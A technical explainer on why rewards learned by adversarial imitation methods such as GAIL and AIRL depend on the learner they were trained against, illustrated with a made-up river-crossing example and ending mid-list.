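# Why rewards learned by adversarial imitation can depend on the learner they were trained against

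## How do imitation methods learn a reward and a policy together?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from demonstrations of behaviour. A reward function assigns a number to each thing an agent might do. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer writes this function, and an algorithm searches by trial and error for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. In IRL, an expert, which may be a human operator or an existing control program, performs the task, and the algorithm looks for a reward function that would account for the demonstrations. This is attractive because people can often demonstrate a task, such as driving, that they could not capture in a formula.

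Most current methods train two neural networks against each other, one learning a reward and the other a policy that imitates the expert. The policy often imitates well, but *EvIL* (Sapora, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) found that new agents trained on the final reward often perform far worse than the expert, even in the environment where the expert gave its demonstrations. One explanation is that the reward describes the current difference between the expert and one particular learner, so it loses its meaning once that learner is gone.

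### A car crossing a city

Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, use the example of a robot car that must cross a city as quickly as possible. The car has an expert's routes to learn from but no reward. The *state* describes the car's situation, which here is the junction where it stands. The *action* is the road it takes out of that junction. A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state, and the *learner* is the policy being trained to imitate the expert. A *trajectory* is one complete drive.

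Suppose the reward for taking a road is minus the minutes spent on it. The *return* of a drive is then the sum of its rewards, usually with a discount factor γ just below 1 that makes later rewards count for less:

return = r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + …

An optimal policy is one with the highest expected return.

The *visitation distribution* of a policy records how often the car passes each junction and takes each road out of it, with the same discounting:

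ρ(s, a) = Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

*Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) calls the visitation distribution ρ(s, a) the occupancy measure and relies on two facts about it. First, a policy's expected return equals the sum of ρ(s, a) r(s, a) over all states and actions, so the policy affects the return only through how often it visits each state and takes each action there. Second, each valid visitation distribution corresponds to exactly one policy, so a learner that matches the expert's distribution also matches the expert's policy.

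Behaviour cloning, the simplest imitation method, doesn't learn a reward. It uses supervised learning on the demonstrations to predict which way the expert turns at each junction. Gammelli and colleagues point out that the cloned car may learn to turn right at a particular junction but have no guidance at one the expert never visited. Small errors also compound, since each wrong turn takes the car further from the demonstrated streets. An IRL method might instead learn that the expert favours roads with higher speed limits and fewer stop signs, which is useful on streets the expert never drove.

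Sapora and colleagues compare how many parameters cloned policies and reward functions need in a road network. With |S| junctions and |A| roads out of each, a cloned policy for one destination needs |S||A| parameters, so covering every destination takes |S|²|A|. A single reward function with |S||A| parameters can serve them all, because a planner can work out the route afterwards. With 1,000 junctions and four roads out of each, the reward function needs 4,000 parameters and the cloned policies need four million. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who described the IRL problem in 2000, called the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", which The Gradient's *Learning from humans* treats as the case for the whole approach. This argument assumes that someone can later use the reward to train a new policy, perhaps for a robot with a different body or a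 car in a city with different roads.

### The classical loop

Early IRL algorithms alternate between proposing a reward and training a policy on it until no improvement remains. A good specimen is the apprenticeship learning algorithm that Pieter Abbeel and Ng published in 2004, which Gammelli and colleagues set out in detail. It describes each state and action by a list of features (speed limit, number of stop signs) and assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of them. In outline:

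```
policies ← { any starting policy }
repeat:
    reward ← the feature weights under which the expert
             beats every policy in the list by the widest margin
    if that margin is below ε: stop
    policy ← reinforcement learning on reward, run to completion
    add policy to policies
return reward, and the policy closest to the expert
```

Each new reward has to separate the expert from every policy found so far. The loop stops when no weights of length at most 1 can separate the expert from all of these policies by more than ε.

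The accompanying guarantee is that if the policy's discounted feature totals lie within ε of the expert's, its return lies within ε of the expert's under any such weights, including the unknown true ones. The recovered weights may still differ from the true ones. Sapora and colleagues nevertheless see a practical reason to trust rewards from this kind of algorithm. Its inner loop optimises each reward to completion, so the procedure repeatedly tests whether a policy trained on its rewards behaves like the expert.

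Ho and Ermon call many IRL algorithms "extremely expensive to run" because that check requires solving a full reinforcement learning problem in each round, which may take a great deal of interaction with the environment. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2023) criticize this approach for solving an easy problem, imitation, by repeatedly solving a harder one.

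*The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example of how much exploration the inner loop can require. In a branching tree, the expert goes left at every step. A proposed reward may place a spurious bonus on some other leaf, and the inner loop then has to search the tree to find it. The number of leaves grows exponentially with depth, and a tree with two branches per step and 20 steps has more than a million. The next reward may put the bonus somewhere else. Most of this exploration doesn't help imitation, which only requires the learner to do well among policies that stay near the expert's path.

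### The adversarial loop

An alternative that needs less computation came from image generation. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) proposed training two networks against each other. A *generator* produces samples, and a *discriminator* estimates the probability that a given sample came from the real data. The discriminator is trained to tell the two sources apart, and the generator is trained to produce samples that the discriminator misclassifies. In the idealised game, with no limit on what either network can represent, the generator eventually reproduces the data distribution exactly and the discriminator outputs ½ for every sample.

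Ho and Ermon carried the scheme over to imitation as generative adversarial imitation learning, or GAIL. The expert's states and actions play the part of the real data, and the learner's take the place of the generated samples. Writing D(s, a) for the discriminator's probability that a state and action came from the expert, the algorithm runs as follows:

```
start with random weights for the policy and for D
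repeat many times:
    collect some trajectories with the current policy
    take a gradient step on D: up on the expert's data,
                               down on the policy's data
    reward(s, a) ← −log(1 − D(s, a))
    take one small reinforcement learning step on the policy,
                               using this reward
return policy
```

(In Ho and Ermon's notation, D is instead the probability that a sample came from the *learner*, and they base the cost to minimise on it. The algorithm is the same.) The policy step uses trust region policy optimisation, which limits how far the policy can move in one update, so that noise in the gradient does not change it too much.

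Ho and Ermon aimed to imitate the expert rather than recover a reward. They observed that many IRL algorithms are judged on how well the resulting policy imitates, and questioned the need to learn a cost function, which does not directly specify how to act. They proved that running IRL with no restriction on the cost, and then reinforcement learning on the result, produces a policy with exactly the expert's visitation distribution. An algorithm could therefore match that distribution directly and skip the intermediate reward. GAIL does this by reducing the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two distributions, a measure of difference that is zero only when they coincide. It uses a discriminator, which Ho and Ermon describe as a "local cost function" that guides the policy from its current behaviour towards more expert-like behaviour.

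GAIL worked as an imitation method. On the harder simulated robots, it almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance. On a 3D humanoid, it matched the expert at every dataset size tested, while behaviour cloning never passed 60% of the expert's performance. GAIL needed about as much interaction with the environment as training the expert on the true reward. An entire GAIL run therefore uses about as much interaction as one pass through the inner loop of a classical method.

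Many variants followed. Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) built a configurable implementation for *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, with more than 50 design choices, including the formula that turns D into a reward. Some versions replace GAIL's −log(1 − D) with log D − log(1 − D), which the later algorithm AIRL introduced. GAIL's formula is always positive, so in tasks where an episode ends when the robot falls over, it rewards the learner just for staying upright. Orsini and colleagues suspected that much of the apparent learning in such tasks came from this bias and had little to do with copying the expert. They also tested an existing remedy, which adds an "absorbing" state to represent the time after an episode ends. With this state added, GAIL's formula lost the large advantage it had shown in those tasks.

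The saving in interaction has a price, which is easiest to see if both loops count as ways of playing one game. Let J(π, f) be the expected return of policy π under reward f. The game is then

min over π, max over f, of J(expert, f) − J(π, f)

where the reward side widens the gap between expert and learner and the policy side closes it. Classical algorithms solve the policy side completely before each change of reward. GAIL and its relatives take a small step on each side in turn, and with that, Sapora and colleagues note, goes any assurance that training from scratch on the final reward will yield something like the expert. Ho and Ermon's theorem does not supply one, since it covers the exact solution of an IRL problem and not whatever discriminator happens to be in memory when training stops. In a GAIL run no policy has ever trained from the beginning on that last reward. The learner reached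 its final form by following a long series of different rewards, each in force for one small step.

### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

Even a perfect IRL algorithm could not determine the expert's reward from its behaviour alone. Every policy is optimal under a reward of zero everywhere, so the zero reward is consistent with any demonstration. Gammelli and colleagues describe several ways to rule out such degenerate answers, such as requiring a wide margin between the expert and other policies, or preferring the least committal reward that fits the data. These methods narrow the set of possible rewards but do not reduce it to one.

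One kind of ambiguity survives in a precise form. Potential-based shaping adds to a reward the change in some function Φ of the state:

r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γ Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

where s′ is the state that follows. If Φ is minus the distance to the destination, the car collects a small bonus at every junction that brings it closer. Along a whole drive the added terms cancel in sequence and leave only −Φ(s₀), which depends on the starting point and is the same for every route. (With a finite drive there is also a term for the last state, which has to be handled separately.) The ranking of policies therefore stays as it was. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, credit this result to Ng and colleagues in 1999, along with its converse: without prior knowledge of how the environment behaves, no other class of changes to the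 reward is sure to preserve the optimal policy.

Shaping does change how fast an agent learns. For example, if Φ equals the best return obtainable from each state and actions have predictable outcomes, an agent can find the optimal route by looking one step ahead. But the game above depends only on a difference between two returns, in which shaping terms cancel, so it does not favour rewards that are easy to learn from, as Sapora and colleagues stress. Two learned rewards can therefore have the same optimal policy even though a new agent takes far longer to learn it from one than from the other.

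Shaping can also do harm when the environment changes. Fu and colleagues consider a learned reward that depends only on state and action and has absorbed a shaping term, so it implicitly encodes which state each action led to under the old dynamics. Suppose the reward for turning left at the station is high because that road used to lead towards the bridge. After the city rebuilds the junction, the left turn leads somewhere else but still gets the high reward.

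### Testing the reward separately from the learner

Someone who only needs a policy for the task at hand can judge a method by how well the jointly trained learner performs. Orsini and colleagues did this in a study of more than 500,000 trained agents. At ten points during training, they ran the current policy for 50 episodes and averaged its return under the environment's true reward. This is a sensible measure of imitation, but it doesn't show whether the discriminator would be useful to a second agent.

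In the *retraining test*, the experimenter freezes the final reward, discards the learner and trains a second policy from scratch in the same environment, using only the frozen reward. The score is the new policy's return under the true reward, or its similarity to the expert. Experimenters usually have the true reward because their "expert" is itself a reinforcement learning agent trained on it, and they hide it only from the imitation algorithm.

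McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, argued for this kind of evaluation in a related field, where rewards are learned from human preferences between behaviours. They called the failures it exposes *relearning* failures and warned that the performance of a policy trained alongside the reward can hide them. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) applies the test to hand-written rewards that have been corrected through feedback. New policies trained with fresh random seeds were near-optimal in traffic control, glucose monitoring and pandemic simulations. The paper recommends training a new policy for the same number of steps as the repair used, because a reward that holds up over one length of training may not hold up over a longer one. The length of training is therefore part of the test, and a new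 policy could fail on a badly shaped reward only because it was trained too briefly.

Transfer is a stricter test still, because the new agent trains on the frozen reward in a *changed* environment. Fu and colleagues tested it separately from imitation. The distinction mattered because GAIL did about as well as their own method on tasks without transfer but failed when the dynamics changed.

Success at one of these aims is weak evidence about the others. *Multi Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Common Sense Reward* (Glazer, Navon and colleagues, 2024) reports that IRL can train its own agent successfully without learning a useful reward. A reward can also work for retraining but fail at transfer, as a gridworld experiment in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) illustrates. The reward was learned by direct regression on the true reward, a much easier problem than IRL, yet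 its values still differed substantially from the true ones. Policies trained on it nevertheless earned almost the same true return as policies trained on the true reward. But if an object that destroys the goal were added, the same learned reward would send the agent straight to that object, for a true return of zero.

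## Why would the learned reward describe the learner as well as the expert?

The game behind adversarial IRL already contains the dependence on the learner, before any neural network comes in. It is

min over π, max over f, of J(expert, f) − J(π, f)

Write p(s, a) for the expert's visitation distribution and q(s, a) for the learner's, both scaled to sum to 1. A policy's expected return is the sum of its visits times the reward, so up to a constant factor the reward side maximises

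Σ (p(s, a) − q(s, a)) f(s, a)

over all states and actions. Suppose f has to lie between −1 and 1. The best choice is +1 wherever the expert goes more often than the learner and −1 wherever it goes less often. Where the two frequencies agree, the term vanishes and f can take any value. If the expert crosses the same bridge on every drive and the learner has come to do the same, the reward side gains nothing by rewarding the bridge, however important it is to the route. Sapora and colleagues describe the reward side in similar terms, as a player that tries to pick out differences between the expert and the *current* learner.

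*Of Moments and Matching* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) shows that the value of this game is zero whenever the expert's policy is among those available to the learner. If the learner copies the expert, every f scores zero, including the true reward, its negative and a random function.

The game does have informative solutions. If the reward side had to choose first and the policy side could answer with its best policy, the best choice would be a reward under which no policy beats the expert. (The zero reward qualifies, so the old ambiguity remains.) Swamy and colleagues show that, under some technical conditions, the game has the same value whichever side chooses first. But a reward that is a best reply to a finished learner may not be safe to choose first. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, always playing rock does as well as anything else against an opponent who mixes the three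 moves evenly, yet a player who always plays rock is easy to beat. Similarly, a discriminator trained against a near-perfect learner isn't penalized if a new agent could earn a high reward by behaving quite unlike the expert.

Swamy and colleagues prove a guarantee only for the policy. If no reward in the class separates the learner from the expert by more than ε per step, the learner's true return over T steps falls short of the expert's by at most an amount proportional to εT.

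### The ratio inside the discriminator

GAIL and its relatives use a classifier in place of a bounded f, and a short calculation gives the best classifier's output. Take equal amounts of data from expert and learner, and consider a single state and action. Its contribution to the discriminator's training objective is

p log D + q log(1 − D)

The slope with respect to D is p/D − q/(1 − D), which is zero when

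D = p / (p + q)

Goodfellow and colleagues proved this for image generators, and nothing in the proof depends on the data being images. Putting the result into AIRL's reward formula gives

log D − log(1 − D) = log(p / (p + q)) − log(q / (p + q)) = log(p / q)

This is the *log-ratio reward*. It is positive where the expert goes more often than the learner, negative where the expert goes less often, and zero where both go equally often.

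Other reward formulas still depend on q. At the optimum, GAIL's −log(1 − D) equals log(1 + p/q), which increases with p/q. In *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods*, Arenz and Neumann (2020) show that the policy maximises the average of some function of p/q for every divergence in a family that includes the Jensen–Shannon and Kullback–Leibler divergences. Unequal amounts of expert and learner data only add a constant to the log-ratio.

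A ratio also carries less information than the two distributions behind it because, as Arenz and Neumann point out, the distributions can't be recovered from the ratio alone. A log-ratio reward of 0.69 means that the expert takes a road about twice as often as the learner, which could be 2% of the time against 1%, or 80% against 40%. An experimenter who saves the reward but discards the learner no longer has the learner's frequency, which is needed to calculate the expert's.

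With more than one state, the log-ratio splits into two parts:

log(p(s, a) / q(s, a)) = log(p(s) / q(s)) + log(expert's probability of a in s / learner's probability of a in s)

The first part compares how often the expert and the learner reach a junction, and the second compares what they do there. Suppose the learner has copied the expert's turns at the station perfectly but seldom reaches it because of a mistake near the start. Every road out of the station then earns a positive reward because of that earlier mistake, even roads the expert rarely takes.

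This calculation assumes an optimal discriminator, but real ones only approach the optimum. Goodfellow and colleagues train theirs a little at a time and note that it stays near its optimum only while the generator changes slowly. A GAIL discriminator likewise takes one gradient step per round, so its weights retain traces of earlier learners, and the reward at the end of training probably reflects a mix of recent learners more than the very last one. The calculation therefore predicts the direction of the effect, but only experiments can show its strength. It also assumes an ordinary discriminator, which sees only states and actions. *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* (Finn, Christiano and colleagues, 2016) proposed also giving the discriminator the learner's own probabilities, so that what it still had to learn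 would depend only on the expert.

### Three ways across the river

The following example is made up, with numbers chosen to make the arithmetic easy. A driver crosses a river once per trip, by bridge, tunnel or ferry. The problem has one state and three actions, so the visitation distribution is the probability of each crossing. The expert mostly takes the bridge. An early learner mostly takes the ferry, and a late learner nearly matches the expert but takes the bridge slightly too often.

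| | Bridge | Tunnel | Ferry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert, p | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Early learner, q₁ | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Reward against q₁, log(p/q₁) | 1.25 | 0 | −1.79 |
| Late learner, q₂ | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Reward against q₂, log(p/q₂) | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.69 |

The reward learned against the early learner looks like a sensible account of the expert's preferences, because it favours the bridge and penalises the ferry. But the tunnel gets exactly zero only because the learner happens to take it as often as the expert does.

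Against the late learner, the order is reversed. The ferry, which the expert takes least, now has the highest reward, and the bridge has the lowest. This ranking is correct for the discriminator's task. The expert takes the ferry twice as often as this learner does, so a ferry trip is better evidence of the expert than a bridge trip is. The best discriminator gives a ferry trip a 0.67 probability of being the expert's, compared with 0.47 for a bridge trip. Although the late learner imitates the expert much better than the early one does, the reward learned against it is a much worse guide to what the expert prefers.

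Near the end of training, the order of the rewards depends on the direction of the learner's remaining errors. The learner (0.60, 0.25, 0.15) is as far from the expert as q₂ but errs in the opposite direction, and its rewards, (0.15, −0.22, −0.41), put the bridge first again. If the learner matches the expert exactly, all three rewards are zero. Arenz and Neumann describe the general case, in which the reward approaches a constant and so gives a new agent no reason to behave like the expert.

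The reversal needs an expert who uses all three crossings. If the expert always took the bridge, no learner could take it more often, and the bridge would keep the highest reward as long as the learner sometimes went another way. Once the learner also always took the bridge, neither set of data would contain a tunnel or ferry trip, and p/(p + q) has no value when both p and q are zero. Goodfellow and colleagues' proof leaves the discriminator undefined in such places. In practice, the reward there is whatever the network outputs, which may still reflect what it learned from earlier mistakes or may have drifted. In a task with many states, a learner can also visit some junctions more often than even a perfectly consistent expert does, and every road out of those junctions then loses reward through the first part of the log-ratio.

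### Why the learner improves anyway

A reward that favours the ferry can teach the learner to prefer the bridge because the learner starts from q₂, where it takes the ferry less often than the expert does.

The argument uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far a policy π has moved from q:

KL(π, q) = Σ π(a) log(π(a) / q(a))

It is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise. Now suppose the learner maximises its average log-ratio reward *minus* its KL divergence from q. The two logarithms combine:

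Σ π(a) log(p(a) / q(a)) − Σ π(a) log(π(a) / q(a)) = Σ π(a) log(p(a) / π(a)) = −KL(π, p)

The learner's old distribution q cancels, leaving the negative of the distance to the expert. This reaches its maximum of zero when π = p, so the expert's policy is optimal for this objective, wherever the learner started.

Raising e to the power of the reward gives p/q, the factor by which the learner should multiply its present probability to match the expert. In the river example, the factors for q₂ are 7/8 for the bridge, 4/3 for the tunnel and 2 for the ferry. They turn 0.80 into 0.70, 0.15 into 0.20 and 0.05 into 0.10, which is exactly the expert's distribution. The same factors, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1, would raise the early learner's ferry use from 60% of trips to about 73%, further from the expert's 10%.

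The KL term matters as much as the reward. If its weight is doubled, the learner moves only part of the way, to about (0.75, 0.18, 0.07). If the weight is cut to a tenth, the learner overshoots and takes the ferry on about 95% of trips. Without the KL term, it would do best to take the ferry every time.

GAIL has no penalty of exactly this form, but its policy update caps the KL divergence between the old and new policies, which is sufficient if the step is small enough. The slope of −KL(π, p) with respect to π(a) is log(p(a)/π(a)) − 1, and the −1 has no effect because the probabilities must sum to 1. At π = q the slope is therefore the log-ratio reward. The reward points in the right direction at the learner's current policy and becomes less accurate as the learner moves away from it. Ho and Ermon justified the cap by the noise in their gradient estimates, but this loss of accuracy is a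 second reason for it, which would apply even with perfect estimates. The convergence proof for the original image generators similarly requires "sufficiently small updates" of the generator, even though it allows the discriminator to reach its optimum every round.

Arenz and Neumann argue that, because the reward depends on the current policy, maximising it reliably reduces the distance to the expert only if the policy takes small steps. They add that the reward does not solve the IRL problem, since a policy that maximises it will not in general match the expert. They then extend the KL argument to tasks with many steps, where the penalty compares whole trajectories and the identity above becomes an inequality. The penalised objective is never higher than minus the distance to the expert, and the two are equal at the current learner. Any policy that scores better than the current learner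 must therefore be closer to the expert, however far it has moved. This still assumes an optimal discriminator, and one round of maximisation may no longer reach p, so the algorithm has to recompute the ratio and repeat.

Arenz and Neumann's experiments give some evidence that the penalty matters in practice. They compared two methods that learn from recorded demonstrations without further interaction with the environment. ValueDICE, an earlier method, uses the log-ratio reward alone, while their own method, O-NAIL, adds the penalty. Both ran on the same code with separately tuned settings. On a simulated running robot called HalfCheetah, ValueDICE did best with a single policy update per round, while O-NAIL did best with 10,000. This would be expected if the log-ratio alone is valid only close to the learner that produced it. The evidence is modest because tuning also changed the learning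 rate and the number of reward updates, and Arenz and Neumann say they were not trying to demonstrate a practical advantage.

### Older methods also reward differences

Inverse reinforcement learning built rewards from differences between the expert and the learner before adversarial training existed. In the classical loop, each new set of feature weights has to separate the expert from the policies found so far. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that finding these weights is the same problem as training a support vector machine, a type of classifier, with the expert labelled 1 and the earlier policies labelled −1. The classical loop therefore already had a kind of discriminator, limited to linear boundaries.

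A second version of their algorithm makes the subtraction explicit. It sets the weights to

w = μ(expert) − μ̄

where μ(expert) holds the expert's feature totals and μ̄ holds those of a mixture of earlier policies, which the algorithm updates each round to bring it closer to the expert.

The river example shows how these weights behave. Give each crossing its own feature, so that the feature totals are just the three probabilities, and start from the early learner:

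1. The first weights are p − q₁ = (0.5, 0, −0.5). They favour the bridge, and since the inner loop trains to completion, the next policy takes the bridge on every trip.
2. The mixture of this policy and q₁ that comes closest to the expert is about (0.74, 0.07, 0.20). Subtracting it from p gives weights of about (−0.04, 0.13, −0.10), and the next policy always takes the tunnel.
3. With that policy in the mixture, the weights become about (0.05, 0.02, −0.07), and the bridge leads again.

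Each of these rewards describes what the policies so far have got wrong, rather than what the expert does. An agent trained on the second one alone would always take the tunnel, which the expert uses on one trip in five. The weights shrink towards zero as the mixture approaches the expert, much as the log-ratio does. If we started from the late learner, the first weights would be (−0.1, 0.05, 0.05), which have the same signs as the log-ratio reward against q₂.

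Abbeel and Ng's algorithm returns all the policies it has found instead of relying on the final weights, and the user either mixes them suitably or picks the best by hand. The classical loop also has two protections that the basic adversarial loop lacks. It compares the expert with all earlier policies, which adversarial methods can partly imitate by storing old learners, and it trains a policy to completion on every reward. When the second set of weights produces a driver who always takes the tunnel, that driver joins the list, and the third set of weights has to correct for it. GAIL would have moved its learner slightly towards the tunnel and then changed the reward, without revealing what behaviour the old reward would eventually produce.

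## Does telling the discriminator the learner's probabilities remove the dependence?

An ordinary discriminator has to estimate the learner's behavior from samples. The experimenter can compute the learner's action probabilities directly, though, because the learner is a program. Finn and colleagues proposed putting those probabilities into the discriminator's formula, so that the trained part only has to model the expert. In theory, this works for whole trajectories. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), the algorithm that made the idea practical, classifies single steps instead, and part of the dependence on the learner returns.

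### The expert as a probability model

The proposal starts from maximum entropy IRL, which Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008. It assumes that the expert chooses trajectories at random, with cheaper ones exponentially more likely:

p(τ) = exp(−c(τ)) / Z

Here τ is a trajectory and c(τ) is its total cost, the negative of its total reward. Z, the *partition function*, is the sum of exp(−c) over all possible trajectories, and dividing by it makes the probabilities sum to 1. Models of this form are called *energy-based models*, with the cost as the energy. Fitting the model means finding the cost function that makes the demonstrations most probable.

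This assumption removes some of the ambiguity in IRL. A reward of zero everywhere no longer fits every expert, because it would make all trajectories equally likely. In the river example, the expert's 70%, 20% and 10% split determines the costs up to an additive constant, so the ferry costs log 7, or about 1.95, more than the bridge.

The formula suits environments where actions have predictable outcomes. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) shows that the formula implies risk-seeking behaviour when outcomes are partly random, and treats it as a special case of a "causal" version without this fault.

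The main computational difficulty is Z. Early applications calculated it exactly, which is practical only in small environments with known dynamics.

### Guided cost learning

Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, estimated Z from samples instead. If a policy produces trajectories with known probabilities q(τ), then

Z = the average, over trajectories drawn from q, of exp(−c(τ)) / q(τ)

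Dividing by q, a technique called importance sampling, corrects for how often the policy produces each trajectory. Suppose the cost of each crossing is −log p, so that the true Z is 1. The early learner takes the bridge on 20% of trips, the tunnel on 20% and the ferry on 60%. Each bridge trip therefore gets a weight of 0.70/0.20 = 3.5, each tunnel trip 1 and each ferry trip 0.17, and over all its trips these weights average to 1. The late learner's weights are different, but they also average to 1.

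The estimate is right on average, though a particular sample can be far off. If a learner took the bridge on only 1% of trips, each bridge trip would count for 70. A batch of 100 trips would have a 37% chance of containing none, and the estimate would then be about 0.3. Guided cost learning therefore keeps training the sampling policy towards trajectories that are cheap under the current cost, since these contribute most to Z:

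```
repeat:
    collect trajectories with the current policy and store them
    update the cost: down on the demonstrations,
                     up on the stored trajectories,
                     weighted by exp(−c)/q
    take a limited step on the policy towards lower cost
return the cost and the policy
```

A maximum entropy version also rewards the policy for being random, as measured by its entropy, −Σ q log q. The optimal policy for a cost c is then the distribution exp(−c)/Z, so a perfect cost and a perfect policy would both reproduce the expert.

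Finn and colleagues checked this on a simulated point mass, using 40 demonstrations from distributions they constructed. With both the weights and the entropy term, the algorithm came close to the true distribution. Without the weights, it got the average path roughly right but produced too much variation around it. Without the entropy term, it produced no variation.

They also had to mix the demonstrations into the sampled trajectories. Otherwise, a small batch may contain nothing that resembles a demonstration, and the network can keep lowering the cost of the demonstrations without raising its estimate of Z. The objective then has no minimum, a problem they often had in practice.

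### The same algorithm as a GAN

In their later paper on generative adversarial networks (GANs), Finn and colleagues showed that a particular discriminator turns adversarial training into guided cost learning. The best discriminator for trajectories is p(τ)/(p(τ) + q(τ)). An ordinary network learns this whole fraction. Their version inserts the known q and uses the energy-based model for p:

D(τ) = (1/Z) exp(−c(τ)) / ((1/Z) exp(−c(τ)) + q(τ))

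Training adjusts the cost c and the number Z. The equivalence rests on three facts:

1. *The best Z is the importance-sampling estimate.* Setting the slope of the discriminator's loss with respect to Z to zero gives Z as the average of exp(−c) / (½ (1/Z) exp(−c) + ½ q) over an equal mixture of expert and learner trajectories. Guided cost learning uses the same estimator once it has added the demonstrations to its samples, with the current model standing in for the expert's unknown probabilities.
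2. *The cost receives the same updates.* At that Z, the slope of the discriminator's loss with respect to the cost's parameters equals the slope of the maximum entropy objective. Both lower the cost of the expert's trajectories and raise the cost of the mixture, weighted by how probable the model considers each trajectory. (The weights count as constants when taking the slope.)
3. *The policy has the same objective.* The learner minimises the average of log(1 − D) − log D, which simplifies to c + log q + log Z. On average this is the expected cost minus the entropy, plus a constant.

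The discriminator therefore learns a maximum entropy cost, and the learner provides the samples for estimating Z. Finn and colleagues add that their estimate of Z is unbiased even if the learner cannot copy the expert exactly.

This small change to the network subtracts log q from the number that the discriminator converts into a probability. But the discriminator is now optimal when (1/Z) exp(−c) = p, which does not involve the learner. Finn and colleagues conclude that the optimal discriminator is "completely independent of the generator", and suggest that this may make training more stable. Strictly, only the learned cost is independent. The discriminator's output still depends on q, as does the policy's reward, which remains log p − log q. An experimenter who wants a reusable reward should therefore save only the cost.

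The GAN link thus makes different predictions for the two kinds of discriminator. An ordinary discriminator's reward should move with the learner, while the reward inside a density-aware one should stay still once it has reached its optimum. The river example shows the difference:

| | Bridge | Tunnel | Ferry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-ratio reward against early learner | 1.25 | 0 | −1.79 |
| log q₁ | −1.61 | −1.61 | −0.51 |
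| Log-ratio reward against late learner | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.69 |
| log q₂ | −0.22 | −1.90 | −3.00 |
| Density-aware reward, log p, against either | −0.36 | −1.61 | −2.30 |

Adding each learner's log-probabilities to the log-ratio reward learned against it gives log p each time, apart from rounding, so the order is now bridge, tunnel, ferry in both cases.

A new agent trained from scratch on log p with an entropy bonus of weight 1 maximises Σ π log p − Σ π log π, which is −KL(π, p), so it ends up with the expert's 70%, 20% and 10%. With the same bonus but the frozen log-ratio reward against the late learner, it would take the ferry on 48% of trips. Without the bonus, an agent trained on log p would always take the bridge, and with a bonus of weight 2 it would take the three crossings on about 52%, 28% and 20% of trips.

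### AIRL judges single steps

Finn and colleagues did not test their discriminator. Fu and colleagues implemented it and found that it learned poorly, because it judges whole trajectories. The probability of a trajectory is a product over all its steps, so small differences multiply. If the expert is 10% more likely than the learner to take each of 100 actions, the whole trajectory is almost 14,000 times more likely under the expert. Fu and colleagues also found that a discriminator trained on trajectories easily overfits. On a simulated four-legged "ant", it led to an average score of 461, compared with 1,359 for GAIL and 1,538 for the expert.

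AIRL applies the same idea to one step at a time:

D(s, a) = exp(f(s, a)) / (exp(f(s, a)) + π(a|s))

π(a|s) is the learner's probability of action a in state s, and f is the learned function. In AIRL, the learner's reward, log D − log(1 − D), equals f(s, a) − log π(a|s), so the learner also receives f plus an entropy bonus. The change raised the ant's score to 1,239. On HalfCheetah, AIRL scored 1,840, about the same as the expert's 1,811.

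When the learner matches the expert, D is ½ everywhere and f equals the logarithm of the expert's action probability. Fu and colleagues identify this with the expert's *advantage*, which is the value of taking an action in a state minus the value of the state itself. The advantage is a valid reward in the original environment, but it is also the expert's policy written in another form. *Adversarial Soft Advantage Fitting* (Barde, Roy and colleagues, 2020) takes a related idea further, using a discriminator that contains two policies, the previous learner and a trainable one. When the discriminator reaches its optimum, the trainable policy is the next learner, so the method needs no reinforcement learning.

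Before the learner matches the expert, AIRL's discriminator doesn't have all the information it would need to make f independent of the learner. Formula D contains the learner's action probabilities π(a|s) but not q(s), how often the learner reaches each state. The best discriminator must still output p(s, a)/(p(s, a) + q(s, a)), and since q(s, a) = q(s) π(a|s), this requires

f(s, a) = log(expert's probability of a in s) + log(p(s) / q(s))

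The second term depends on the learner. In the ordinary log-ratio reward, the same term gives every road out of the station a bonus when the learner seldom reaches the station. The river example doesn't show this dependence because it has only one state.

Two earlier analyses of AIRL disagree on this point. *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* (2019) shows that AIRL's policy maximises the log-ratio reward when the discriminator is optimal. *f-IRL* (2020) argues that this analysis treats AIRL's discriminator as an ordinary one. If AIRL's discriminator, which is given the learner's probabilities, did reach that optimum, f would depend on the current policy and would no longer be a stationary reward.

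Fu and colleagues' proof relies on a related condition, that the learner is already optimal for the current f. The discriminator's updates match those of maximum entropy IRL only when this holds. Training the learner to optimality before each discriminator update would ensure it, but AIRL's small alternating steps do not.

### Separating the reward from the shaping

Even a perfect advantage would transfer badly to a changed environment, because it judges each action by where that action used to lead. Fu and colleagues therefore split f into two learned functions:

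f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γ h(s′) − h(s)

The function h absorbs potential-based shaping, while g depends only on the current state and becomes the reward to reuse. Fu and colleagues prove that g equals the true reward up to a constant, and h the expert's value function up to a constant, if

- the true reward depends only on the state,
- each action has a predictable outcome,
- f has reached its optimum, the expert's advantage, and
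- the environment is *decomposable*.

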